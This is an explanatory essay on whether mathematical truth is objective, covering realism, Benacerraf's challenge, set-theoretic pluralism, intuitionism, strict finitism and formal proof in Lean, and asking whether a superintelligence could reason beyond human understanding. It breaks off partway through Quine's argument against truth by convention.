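# Is Mathematical Truth Objective, and Could a Superintelligence Reason in Ways Humans Cannot Follow?

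## What separates a true statement from a proved one and an understood one?

Mathematicians establish results by proof, an argument that leads from statements they already accept to a new one by steps that admit no exception. Philosophers disagree about what such an argument establishes. Realists hold that mathematical facts exist independently of minds and languages, and that people discover them through proof. Others hold that mathematics depends on human minds or on rules that people have adopted. A newer question is whether a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking, could prove theorems by reasoning that no human can follow.

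Whether mathematical truth is objective doesn't determine whether people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning. A statement can be true without anyone having proved it, and people can have a proof that none of them understands. So even if mathematical facts exist independently of us, we can't safely infer that people could see whatever a stronger mind pointed out. Nor can we safely infer, if mathematics is a human product, that a very different mind might produce something people wouldn't recognise as mathematics. Even a short theorem can show how truth, proof and understanding differ.

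### The theorem as a picture

Add up the odd numbers from 1 and the running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16. These are squares, and the theorem is that the pattern never breaks: for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n².

Here is the case n = 4, with a different digit for each odd number in the sum.

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The grid contains one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s, and each group wraps around the square before it. To enlarge a square with k entries on a side, you add k down the right, k along the bottom and one in the corner. That makes 2k + 1, which is the next odd number.

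Someone who notices this knows why the theorem holds and can use the idea to prove other results. For example, ThatsMaths' *Proofs without Words* (2023) adds a column of height n to the same square to show that the first n even numbers sum to n² + n. In general, understanding a proof means grasping why the result holds, and a good test is whether a person can explain the argument, adapt it and reuse it.

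The picture shows only four rows, while the theorem covers infinitely many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* (2015) identifies unwarranted generalisation as the main danger with diagrams, because a drawing always has features that the general case lacks, and the viewer may rely on one of them without noticing. The entry mentions the odd-number picture but leaves open whether it counts as a proof. A strict standard requires the viewer to check explicitly that the method works for every n, which people who merely look at the picture don't do. A more relaxed standard requires only that they would have noticed if the method failed for some n. Nelsen, who edited a well-known collection of such pictures, wrote that they "are not really proofs".

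People also disagree about how a viewer reasons from such a picture. *Visual thinking and simplicity in proof* (Cain, 2018) discusses a similar picture for the sum 1 + 2 + … + n. It reports the philosopher Brown's observation that opinion divides about evenly between those who think the picture contains a hidden proof by induction (the method described below) and those who think it only suggests one. Brown himself thinks no induction is needed, and that some diagrams help the mind's eye as telescopes help the ordinary eye. For the odd numbers, at least, the count "k, plus k, plus one" seems to be what establishes the result on any of these readings, and it doesn't depend on k being 3.

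### The theorem by induction

To prove something about all whole numbers by induction, you show that it holds for the first one, and that whenever it holds for a number n, it also holds for n + 1. The first step is trivial, since 1 = 1². For the second, suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, so the new total is n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². The theorem holds for 1, so it holds for 2, and so for 3, and so on.

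This is an informal proof, an argument in ordinary language and symbols meant to convince and instruct trained readers. It does not justify the school algebra it uses, or the principle of induction itself. A reader who kept asking "why?" would eventually reach the axioms, the statements that a theory takes as its starting points without proof. A theorem is any statement that follows from the axioms by the theory's rules of inference. The usual axioms for the whole numbers are called Peano arithmetic. A few of them fix how zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication behave. The rest are instances of induction: for any property that can be expressed in the language of arithmetic, if 0 has it, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

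Two small checks give the reader certainty about infinitely many cases, which the picture could not do on the strict standard. Some mathematicians still find the proof unsatisfying. *The two-sided approximation and counting method* (2022) objects that the induction proof of this theorem does not explain why it is true. You also have to know the answer, n², before you start. Philosophers disagree about whether inductive proofs ever explain their results, as Cain notes. The objection is a little harsh here, because the 2n + 1 in the algebra is the L-shaped layer in the picture. But a student can verify the algebra without seeing the layer, and so have a proof without much understanding of the theorem.

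### The theorem for a machine

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of formal proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a finite sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Checking whether a sequence meets this condition takes no insight, so a machine can do it.

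Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has ever tried to publish in this form, and the length of such proofs explains why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* gives the example of a one-line argument from a first course in algebra that grows to approximately 30 lines of formal logic. Mathematicians commonly hold what that article calls the standard view of proof, that anyone with enough patience could expand a sound informal proof in this way.

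Proof assistants supply most of the patience. A proof assistant is a program in which people (or, these days, AI systems) write formal proofs and have the computer check them. In Lean, a widely used one, the odd-number theorem begins like this. The steps are those of *A Formal Proof That the Sum of the First n Odd Naturals* (2026), with some names changed:

```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * k + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
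  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ m ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]
    ring
```

The first two lines are the statement. Lean counts from 0, so the odd numbers appear as 2k + 1 for k from 0 to n − 1. Imperial College London's *induction* explains that the `induction` command replaces the single goal with two: prove the claim for zero, and prove that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. In the zero case the sum has no terms, and `simp`, a simplifying routine, proves the claim. In the other case, `ih` is the assumption that the claim holds for m. The `rw` line splits the last odd number off the sum and replaces the rest with m². That leaves m² + (2m + 1) = (m + 1)², which `ring` proves by algebra.

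Even this is only a set of instructions. `simp` and `ring` are large programs that search for the missing steps, so they could contain mistakes. Lean's designers therefore required them to produce a complete derivation in a very small, rigid language, which a separate program, the kernel, checks against the rules of Lean's logic. *What is the kernel?* explains that a bug in the proof search does no harm as long as the kernel is correct, and that the kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own versions and compare results. According to the University of Nottingham's *Introduction to formal reasoning*, Lean is named for this reliance on a small core of rules and axioms.

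When the kernel accepts `odd_sum`, the statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the file uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* stresses that the statement may still not mean what its author intended. If someone had typed `2 * k + 1` but given k the wrong range, the kernel might have certified a different fact about numbers.

The reader learns very little from the formal version about why the statement is true. Anyone who has seen the picture can recognise the L-shaped layer in `2 * m + 1`, but someone with only the kernel's derivation would have to work to find it. They could still rely on the result and build on it. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, wrote in Asterisk that mathematicians who collaborate through a proof checker don't need to fully understand each other's work.

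### What axioms leave open

A proof always starts from particular axioms, and with different axioms the same statement may have no proof. For the odd-number theorem, suppose the axioms include the basic facts about addition and multiplication, plus two that define the running total T: T(0) = 0, and T(n + 1) = T(n) + 2n + 1. Without induction, we can prove each individual case, such as T(3) = 9, but not that T(n) = n² for every n. This is because the axioms also hold in a number system where the theorem is false. Logicians know how to build systems that contain the ordinary whole numbers and, beyond all of them, some extra "infinite" ones. In such a system, let T(x) be x² for ordinary x and x² + 1 for infinite x. The axioms all hold, since for infinite x we have (x² + 1) + 2x + 1 = (x + 1)² + 1, but the theorem fails, so it can't be proved from them. Its negation can't be proved either, because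 the axioms also hold in the ordinary numbers, where the theorem is true.

Logicians then call the statement independent of the axioms. Independence is a relation between a statement and a list of axioms, so it doesn't settle whether the statement is true. The odd-number theorem is true of the ordinary numbers, but the list was too short to prove it. Adding induction makes it provable.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that nobody can repair every such gap with a list of axioms that settles all of arithmetic. His first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any theory that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), has axioms that a mechanical procedure can recognise, and contains enough elementary arithmetic. For every such theory, there is a statement of arithmetic that it neither proves nor disproves.

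The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out the argument in detail. Call the theory F. Proofs in F are finite strings of symbols, so one can assign each a code number, and "this number codes a proof of that formula" becomes a claim about numbers that F can express. Gödel used this to construct a sentence G such that F proves the equivalence "G if and only if no number codes a proof of G in F". Suppose F proved G. Then F could also prove that a number coding that proof exists and so, by the equivalence, prove the negation of G. A consistent theory can't prove both, so if F is consistent, no number codes a proof of G in F. G is equivalent to that claim, so G is true.

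On the usual reading, arithmetical statements are about the ordinary whole numbers and are true or false of them whether or not anyone has a proof. Gödel's theorem then shows that truth and provability in F differ, because G is true but F cannot prove it. An intuitionist, for whom a mathematical statement is true only if there is a mental construction that proves it, can accept the theorem in full without accepting this interpretation. For the intuitionist, the theorem shows that no single formal system captures everything people can prove.

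The Encyclopedia entry emphasizes that provability is relative to a system, so Gödel did not find truths that nobody can prove at all, as is often thought. One can always add G to the axioms, which makes its proof one line long, though the enlarged theory then has a new unprovable sentence of its own. A less artificial example is Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain number sequences built by a simple rule always end at 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 with methods that go beyond Peano arithmetic, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. Mathematicians still count it as true, but they have no such agreement about some other independent statements, most famously the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets.

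### Three questions and some vocabulary

So there are three separate questions about 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n². Is it true regardless of us? Does what counts as a proof of it (the picture, the induction, or only the Lean file) depend on us? And can we understand a particular proof of it?

People combine the answers in different ways. Someone may think the theorem was true before there were any mathematicians, and also think that communities decide how much detail a proof needs. Gödel believed that mathematical facts are independent of us, but was inclined to think that human reason could solve every mathematical problem. An intuitionist could disagree with him on both points, holding that truth depends on mental constructions and that some of these are too long for any human to carry out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole holds that mathematical objects are social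 constructions but are still objective.

Cole's view sounds contradictory only if "objective" means "independent of people". A narrower definition is more useful, in which a question is objective if at most one of two people who disagree about it can be right. Whether a chess position is checkmate is objective in this sense, although people invented chess. Realism is a stronger claim, about why mathematical questions have right answers. Something is intersubjective, by contrast, if it holds because a community shares it. For example, a journal may let authors skip the algebra in the induction step. If mathematicians changed their habits, the journal would stop allowing this, but no one would have discovered an error.

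Something can be "out of reach" in practice or in principle. Nobody will ever add up the first 10³⁰ odd numbers one at a time, since a computer doing a billion additions a second would need about thirty trillion years. The sum is out of reach in practice by that route, but the theorem gives the answer, 10⁶⁰, immediately. Something is out of reach in principle when no amount of time, paper or help would bring it closer. If F is consistent, a proof of G inside F is out of reach in this sense, because no such proof exists. It is harder to tell which kind of limit applies to human understanding, because the answer depends on what we hold fixed. A person working from memory can follow less than the same person with a library and a good teacher.

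## Is mathematical truth independent of human minds?

Realists think the odd-number theorem was true before anyone proved it. It covers numbers that nobody will ever write down, and it seems strange to suppose that it became true on the day somebody proved it. The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that mathematical reality lies outside us, and that the theorems mathematicians grandly call their creations are only notes of their observations. Gödel, another realist, thought people have something like a perception of sets.

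A realist need not believe in a realm of abstract objects, though. Gaifman (2012), in *On Ontology and Realism in Mathematics*, starts from factual questions, which have a determinate answer whether or not we know it or can find it. A realist about the whole numbers, in this sense, thinks that "how many primes are there below 10¹⁰⁰⁰?" has a right answer, whatever numbers turn out to be. Gaifman adds that incompleteness has made it more plausible that we can't know some mathematical truths because human capacities are limited.

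### The case for realism

Mathematicians can't make a theorem come out the way they want, and they often spend years trying to prove things that turn out to be false. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel used this to argue against the view that we created the whole numbers. If we had, he said, we ought to know all their properties, because they could have only those we gave them. He considered the objection that engineers can't always predict what their machines will do, and answered that engineers work with materials they didn't make.

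The objection seems stronger than he allowed. People invented the rules of chess, but players had to discover that a king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king. In *Objectivity of logical/mathematical truth?*, the logician Feferman (1997) listed chess, money and marriage as socially constructed concepts that people can still communicate about more or less objectively. He thought mathematics was a construction of this kind too. So surprise is good evidence that the consequences of our starting points don't depend on us, but much weaker evidence that the starting points themselves don't.

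Mathematicians working independently also tend to reach the same results. In the 1820s the Hungarian János Bolyai and the Russian Nikolai Lobachevsky worked out the same non-Euclidean geometry without knowing of each other. Realists explain this by saying that both were exploring the same thing. Two people might instead agree because they have the same kind of brain and similar textbooks, but the realist explanation is at least simple.

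Mathematicians agree less about axioms. In *Intuition and Observation*, Ash and Clarke-Doane examine Bertrand Russell's idea, which Gödel took up, that axioms are like laws of nature. Mathematicians choose axioms that fit their intuitions, as scientists choose laws that fit their observations. But scientists nearly all agree about the observations, whereas mathematicians dispute the intuitions. According to the axiom of choice, for example, for any collection of non-empty sets that don't overlap, there is a set with exactly one member from each. This implies that any two sets are the same size or one is larger than the other, which sounds obvious. It also implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Ash and Clarke-Doane think that we should either give up the axiom or stop trusting our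 intuitions about space, depending on which change would best fit with everything else we believe.

The third argument relies on science rather than intuition. Physicists state their theories in terms of numbers, functions and abstract spaces, and nobody has shown how to rewrite all of modern physics without them. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that when experiments support a theory, they also support the mathematics in it. This argument doesn't cover the large parts of set theory that have no application. Clarke-Doane's *Set-Theoretic Pluralism and the Benacerraf Problem* also quotes the philosopher Mary Leng on a difference between numbers and electrons. If there were no electrons, we would expect experiments to go differently, but it is hard to say what would be different if there were no numbers. The success of science may therefore justify our belief in mathematics, but we still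 lack an explanation of how our beliefs came to match the mathematical facts.

### Benacerraf's challenge

Paul Benacerraf made this the central problem for realism in a 1973 paper, "Mathematical Truth". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* presents it as a clash between plausible accounts of mathematical truth and plausible accounts of mathematical knowledge. Step by step, the argument is:

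1. Mathematical sentences mean what they appear to mean. Benacerraf compared "There are at least three large cities older than New York" with "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". Certain cities make the sentence about cities true, so certain numbers should make the sentence about numbers true.
2. Numbers and sets have no location and don't cause anything.
3. To know something about an object, a person needs some causal connection with it.
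4. So nobody knows anything about numbers or sets.

People obviously know some arithmetic, so at least one of the premises must be false. The causal requirement on knowledge is the easiest to give up, and most philosophers have abandoned it for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

Hartry Field restated the challenge in 1989 without that requirement. He lets the realist assume that the standard axioms are true, and even that we have good reasons to believe them. The realist must still explain why mathematicians' beliefs match the facts so well. For vision, we have the beginnings of an explanation from evolution and the workings of the eye and brain. There seems to be nothing comparable for sets, and Field argues that if no explanation is possible, this undermines the beliefs. Clarke-Doane compares the situation to testing a liquid for a compound with a machine that reads "positive". If we then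 learn that the machine was stuck on that reading, the compound may still be there, but we have lost our reason to think so. Gödel's comparison with perception may explain why it is reasonable to trust axioms that seem true, but it doesn't explain why such axioms should usually be true.

The analogy is imperfect because most realists think that mathematical facts couldn't have been different. A machine stuck on "positive" would never mislead us about a liquid that had to contain the compound. But our mathematical beliefs could have been different, and Clarke-Doane suggests that the challenge is about whether they are "safe", meaning that we couldn't easily have arrived at false ones by the same methods.

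It is hard to see how we could easily have come to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but easier to see how we could have accepted different principles of set theory. Clarke-Doane's *Objectivity and Evaluation* quotes an example from the set theorist Joel David Hamkins. In some models of set theory (structures in which its axioms hold), a smaller set can have just as many subsets as a larger one. Set theorists could easily have come to regard these models as strange and to think that they violated a basic principle about size. If there is only one true universe of sets, we would need some luck to have chosen the right principles for it.

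### The pluralist reply

One reply begins with Euclid's parallel postulate, which is that if two straight lines cross a third, and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180°, the two lines meet on that side. It implies that through a point not on a given line, only one line never meets the given line.

The inside of a circle can serve as a model of the hyperbolic geometry that Bolyai and Lobachevsky found. In this model, "point" means a point inside the circle, and "line" means a straight chord without its endpoints. Given a chord and a point not on it, many other chords pass through the point without meeting the first, so the parallel postulate fails. If we also give "distance" and "angle" suitable new meanings, Euclid's other axioms all hold.

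Physicists can investigate by measurement whether the parallel postulate is true of physical space. Clarke-Doane thinks it is misconceived to ask whether the postulate is true in pure mathematics, because it is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones. Once someone says which lines they mean, there is nothing left to disagree about. Even a convinced realist can accept this.

Pluralists extend the same treatment to set theory, where it has much wider consequences because mathematicians can define nearly everything else they study in terms of sets. On the usual version of pluralism, every consistent theory of sets is true of some set-like objects that exist independently of us. That would answer Benacerraf's challenge, because mathematicians would only need consistent beliefs about sets to have true ones.

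Even if there are many kinds of mathematical objects, our axioms are true only if they describe the ones we are talking about. Suppose that besides sets there are "shmets", which are like sets except that the axiom of choice fails for them. People who rejected the axiom but were still talking about sets would be wrong, however many shmets there were. So pluralists must also assume that anyone who accepted different axioms would be using the word "set" for something else.

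This view gives up objectivity, because in an argument over axioms neither side need be wrong. Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, compares this with simultaneity in the theory of relativity. Whether two events are simultaneous relative to a particular reference frame doesn't depend on us, but different frames give different answers, and no frame's answer is the real one. Clarke-Doane concludes that realism and objectivity, which people often treat as the same thing, are in tension. A larger mathematical reality makes it easier for our beliefs to be true of some part of it, but leaves less for two people to disagree about. We can still ask which concept of set we ought to use, but that is a practical question.

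Some of pluralism's consequences are hard to accept. Physicists describe regions of spacetime as sets of points, and some set theories guarantee that a family of such regions has an intersection while others do not. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) accepts that if pluralism is right, there may be no final answer about whether the intersection really exists.

Pluralists may also be no better able to answer Benacerraf than other realists. They have no more causal contact with sets than anyone else. Clarke-Doane argues that their advantage, if they have one, is that their beliefs are safer, meaning that they could less easily have been false. This depends on the broadly empirical claim that set theorists could easily have ended up with other axioms, which Hamkins's example suggests but nobody has yet established. If they couldn't have, then someone who believes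 in a single universe of sets may also have safe beliefs about it.

### The continuum hypothesis

The best-known test case is the continuum hypothesis, which requires some background on infinite sizes. Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. By this standard there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since we can pair each n with 2n. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers, which include all the infinite decimals, are more numerous than the whole numbers. Given any list of infinite decimals, one for each whole number, we can build a new decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. We use only the digits 4 and 5 so that the new number has only one decimal form. It differs from every entry, so the list can't include every real number.

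The continuum hypothesis is that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. Gödel showed in the 1930s that it can't be disproved from the standard axioms of set theory, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it can't be proved from them either. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent.

Gödel thought the question still had an answer, and that mathematicians should look for new axioms to settle it. A pluralist thinks the hypothesis is true of some universes of sets and false of others, and that there is nothing more of mathematical interest to find out. Hamkins calls this collection of universes the multiverse, and argues that accepting it fits what set theorists do better than insisting on a single universe. They build and compare these universes all the time, and have what he calls "a robust experience in those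 worlds". Clarke-Doane replies that the universes can't have caused the experience, so it is unclear how their existence would explain it. This seems right, although the experience still makes it harder to dismiss all but one of the universes as a technical trick.

Feferman reached a similar conclusion about the continuum hypothesis without believing in a multiverse. The hypothesis is about arbitrary sets of real numbers, and he argued that the idea of an arbitrary set is too vague to give the hypothesis a definite meaning. We have a clear picture of how to get from one whole number to the next, but not of every possible collection of whole numbers, including those that no rule describes.

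The continuum hypothesis is independent of the standard axioms, but the axiom of choice is also independent of the other standard axioms, and most mathematicians accept it. Independence alone therefore can't be the reason for treating the continuum hypothesis differently. People who call the hypothesis indeterminate usually assume it is undecidable in some sense that typical axioms aren't. In *What is Absolute Undecidability?*, Clarke-Doane asks what that sense could be.

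### Why arithmetic seems different

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13 or 17 and 19. 韩 (September 2026) reported in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* that the statistician Weijie Su, working with an OpenAI model, had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. Su said that a proof of the conjecture itself was still a long way off.

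Suppose the twin prime conjecture is true of the ordinary whole numbers, but someone adopts the axiom that there is a last pair of twin primes. If we kept calculating, we would find another pair beyond any ordinary one, so their theory could only be true of a system with extra "infinite" numbers, like the one in which the odd-number theorem failed. The conjecture could then, like the parallel postulate, be true of one system and false of another, but most people would say that this theory is simply wrong about the whole numbers. There is no similar way to show that someone is wrong about the continuum hypothesis. Adding it or its negation to the standard axioms yields no new theorems of arithmetic, so no calculation with whole numbers could count for either side.

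Some mathematicians seem to treat a statement about sets as meaningful if it has consequences in arithmetic. In *The boundary of objective mathematics*, Budnik (2009) objects that such consequences don't make a statement objective, because different theories can have the same ones. The objection is sound, and it suggests that the boundary of objective mathematics lies between arithmetic and much of set theory.

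Any list of axioms we can write down for the whole numbers also holds in systems with extra numbers. A sceptic can therefore ask how we rule out these systems when we say "1, 2, 3 and so on", and what entitles us to talk about "the ordinary whole numbers". Hamkins shares this doubt and thinks there may be no single standard version of the whole numbers.

It is hard to stop there, because proofs are finite sequences, so anyone who gives up a definite notion of "finite" also loses a definite notion of "proof". The philosopher Peter Koellner raised a version of this problem for pluralists. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory of the usual kind can't prove its own consistency. So if ZF, the standard set theory without the axiom of choice, is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "ZF is inconsistent". Pluralists who think that every consistent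 theory is true of something must then accept that the enlarged theory is too. Either they have contradicted themselves, or "inconsistent" has a different meaning in the enlarged theory, and there is no longer a plain fact about which theories are consistent.

Clarke-Doane illustrates the difficulty with a computer that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. It will not stop after one minute, two, or three, but in a number system that includes infinite numbers, it may "stop" after an infinite number of minutes. If neither this system nor the standard one is privileged, there is no fact about whether the computer would ever stop. This would affect physics too, because an inconsistent theory implies every prediction. If there is no plain fact about whether a physical theory is consistent, there is none about whether an experiment confirms it.

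Clarke-Doane's position is therefore a partial defence of Leopold Kronecker, the nineteenth-century mathematician who is supposed to have said that God made the whole numbers and everything else is the work of man. Clarke-Doane agrees that the whole numbers are special, because he thinks there is only one version of them, but he holds that the rest of mathematics also exists independently of human minds, in countless versions.

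The argument from consistency strictly supports a little less than this. If a theory is inconsistent, a search will find the contradiction at some definite step, but no finite search through the numbers could confirm or refute the twin prime conjecture. So someone could accept that there are facts about which computers stop and still hesitate to say the same about twin primes. The minimal fragment of arithmetic that pluralists need to state their own view may not include the conjecture. But the conjecture is about the same numbers that count the computer's steps, and it would be odd to trust our grasp of them in one case and not in the other.

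### Intuitionism

Intuitionists do not accept that the twin prime conjecture must already be true or false. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded intuitionism in the early twentieth century, thought that language records mental constructions only imperfectly. His student Arend Heyting turned Brouwer's ideas into an account of what a proof must provide. To prove "A or B", you must prove A or prove B. To prove that a number with some property exists, you must give the number or a method for finding it.

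These requirements rule out some ordinary proofs, including a well-known proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational. A rational number is a ratio of two whole numbers, and √2 is irrational. The number √2 raised to the power √2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, a and b can both be √2. If it is irrational, a can be that number and b can be √2. Then aᵇ is √2 raised to the power √2 × √2, which is (√2)² = 2.

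Intuitionists reject the step "either it is rational or it is not" because the proof doesn't show which is the case, so it doesn't tell us what a is. The step relies on the law of excluded middle, which intuitionists use only where someone has proved one of the alternatives or has a method for deciding between them. They accept the theorem itself, because there is another proof. Let a be √2 and b be log₂ 9, the power to which we must raise 2 to get 9. Then aᵇ is 3, and we can show directly that a and b are both irrational.

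Michael Dummett defended the same logic from the 1970s on, but his reasons concerned language rather than private mental activity. He argued that we learn what mathematical statements mean by learning how people use them, and above all what counts as proving them. Nothing a speaker does, he thought, could show that they understand what it would be for a statement to be true if nobody could ever recognise a proof of it. He concluded that we shouldn't explain a statement's meaning in terms of a truth we might never be able to recognise. A realist can answer that understanding the parts of a statement is enough to understand the whole. Someone who knows what "prime", "pair" and "infinitely many" mean seems to know what the twin prime conjecture says, whether or not there could be a proof.

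Either way, the construction must belong to some mind, and it matters whose. An intuitionist will usually agree that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π either is or isn't a 7, because there is a method for calculating it. But no human could finish the calculation, and neither could any computer we know how to build. The method settles the question only for an idealised reasoner with our methods and as much time and memory as it needs.

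If truth depends on what an idealised reasoner could construct, it doesn't depend on how long people live or how much they can remember. Intuitionism therefore ties mathematical truth to human minds much less closely than it first appears to.

### Strict finitism

Mathematical truth does depend on human limits if we refuse to idealise what people can do. Strict finitists, or ultrafinitists, accept only the numbers and proofs that someone could actually produce. The logician Harvey Friedman asked the most famous of them, the Russian mathematician Alexander Yessenin-Volpin, whether 2¹ was real, then 2², then 2³ and so on. Yessenin-Volpin said yes each time, but waited longer before each answer. It became clear that he would never say no, and that the delay before he said yes to 2¹⁰⁰ would be longer than anyone could wait.

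Dummett objected in a 1975 paper, "Wang's Paradox", that the idea of what we can actually do is incoherent. Suppose a number is reachable if someone could count to it in practice. Zero is reachable. If a number is reachable, so is the next one, since anyone who could count to n could also count one further. By induction, every number is reachable, but 10¹⁰⁰ plainly isn't. Strict finitists need a collection of numbers that includes the number after each of its members yet comes to an end, and Dummett concluded that there is no such collection.

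A strict finitist can refuse to use induction here and go through the argument one number at a time. Reaching the contradiction would then take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so by their own standard there is no proof of it. Yessenin-Volpin was more or less acting this out. But their mathematics is then founded on a vague word. The same puzzle arises for "heap" and "child". We don't conclude that there are no children, but we also don't use "child" to define what a proof is. Clarke-Doane notes a related problem. The usual definition of a formal system relies on procedures with no limit on their length, and it remains unclear what strict finitists could replace it with.

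### Wright's tests for objectivity

Crispin Wright proposed several tests of objectivity that don't assume any of these views in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). Shapiro (2007) applies them to mathematics in *The Objectivity of Mathematics*, partly to find out whether they are good tests.

One test of objectivity is whether a subject is epistemically constrained, meaning that people could know every truth in it. Humour is plausibly like this, because it is hard to make sense of a joke that is funny even though nobody could ever tell. A subject that contains unknowable truths passes the test and looks objective.

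Whether mathematics passes the test depends on what "could" means. For actual people, the digit of π shows that it does. For idealised people, the question is open. *Absolute Provability and Safe Knowledge of Axioms* calls a statement absolutely provable if it can in principle be known by a normal mathematical process, without restricting this to any one formal system. Gödel thought his theorems showed only that at least one of two claims must be true. As Koellner states them, the claims are that no machine could match the mathematical mind, and that there are mathematical truths even an idealised human mind can't prove. Nobody has established which claim is true.

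Another test is cognitive command. A subject has cognitive command if we can know in advance that when two people disagree about it, and vagueness isn't to blame, at least one of them has made a mistake such as a slip in reasoning or overlooking evidence. If two people get different answers to 417 × 36, at least one of them has miscalculated. But two set theorists who disagree about the continuum hypothesis might know all the same theorems and have made no mistakes.

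The philosopher Timothy Williamson thought this test was too easy to pass, and Wright (1994) reports and answers the criticism in *Realism, Pure and Simple?* The worry might arise because, if believing something false counts as a cognitive mistake, then whenever two people contradict each other, one of them has made a mistake, whatever the subject. The test is useful only if we can identify the mistake without first deciding who is right. We can do this for multiplication, but it is much harder for axioms.

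Wright also asks whether a subject has a wide cosmological role, meaning that its facts help to explain things outside the subject. Arithmetic does this when it explains what people can do with physical objects. For example, someone with 191 square tiles cannot lay them all in a rectangle more than one tile wide, because 191 is prime. As far as anyone knows, the continuum hypothesis does not help to explain anything outside mathematics.

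Shapiro leans towards the view that mathematics is objective. The tests seem to support this for arithmetic, but someone could accept those results and still be a pluralist about sets.

### If a stronger reasoner has the proof

If a reasoner much stronger than us used axioms we already accept to prove something no human could have proved, a realist would say it had discovered something that was already true, however hard the proof was. In November 2026, after working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, the company's Levent Alpöge published a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026). A realist would think the hypothesis equally true if the proof were four lines long or did not exist.

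The case is different if the reasoner settles the continuum hypothesis by adopting a new axiom that seems obvious to it. Someone who believes in a single universe of sets has to face Benacerraf's challenge again. Greater speed and memory would make the reasoner better at deduction, but they wouldn't put it in contact with sets, so we would still need a reason to expect what seems obvious to it to be true. A pluralist avoids this problem by holding that if the new axiom is consistent with the others, it is true of some sets, and that people who reject it are not mistaken either. But the pluralist still has to know that the axioms are consistent, and the reasoner could be wrong about that.

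For an intuitionist, whether the proof establishes the theorem depends on how the proof works. If it provides a construction that no human could carry out, the theorem is still true, provided we count the constructions of idealised reasoners. If it relies on excluded middle, as much of the mathematics in Lean does, it may not establish the theorem, however capable its author is.

A strict finitist who measures everything by human abilities would say that a proof people can't follow doesn't make anything true. They could instead say that the theorem is true for a stronger reasoner that can follow the proof, but not for us. But then the stronger reasoner would have different whole numbers from ours, and its theorems would not be about our numbers.

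## Is proof a convention of the mathematical community?

Intuitionists think mathematical truth depends on what a mind could construct, while conventionalists think mathematical statements are true because of rules people have adopted. A separate claim is that the mathematical community decides which arguments are accepted as proofs. This claim could be true even if conventionalism is false, just as a jury decides whether a defendant is legally guilty, but its verdict doesn't change what the defendant did.

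### Truth by convention

People chose every rule of the modern calendar, from the seven-day week to the skipping of three leap years in every four centuries. Under these rules, dates and weekdays repeat every 400 years, and in that time the 13th of the month falls on a Friday 688 times, more often than on any other day. As in chess, this result follows from the rules without anyone having chosen it.

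A conventionalist can reply that "follows from" means we can derive the result by arithmetic and logic, and that these are also rules people have adopted. But this reply works only if logic itself is conventional.

Rudolf Carnap defended the best-known view of this kind. In the 1930s he proposed a "principle of tolerance", by which anyone may build whatever logic they like as long as they state its rules clearly. In 1950 he extended the idea to questions about what exists. He called the rules for talking about a kind of thing a linguistic framework. Within the framework of whole numbers, the answer to "Is there a prime greater than 100?" is yes, because the rules let us prove that 101 is prime. Carnap thought that philosophers who ask whether numbers really exist could only sensibly be asking whether to adopt the framework, which depends on how useful it is.

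Unlike the pluralists, Carnap saw no need for independently existing objects, so he could avoid Benacerraf's challenge. On his view, we know that 101 is prime because we know how to apply our own rules.

### Quine's regress

Quine's 1936 paper "Truth by Convention" contains the most famous objection. Morris argues in *Quine against Lewis (and Carnap) on Truth by Convention* that Quine's target was the philosopher C. I. Lewis, although many readers take it to be Carnap. On Morris's account, Quine only later came to think that the same criticisms worked against Carnap.

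There are infinitely many logical truths, so people can't have adopted them one at a time. They would have to adopt general rules and then apply them. One such rule might be:

R. Whenever a statement A and the statement "if A, then B" are both true, B is true.

Now suppose we accept these two statements about some month:

1. The 1st is a Sunday.
2. If the 1st is a Sunday, then the 13th is a Friday.

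We want to conclude:

3. The 13th is a Friday.

R says nothing about Fridays, so we first have to apply it to this case:

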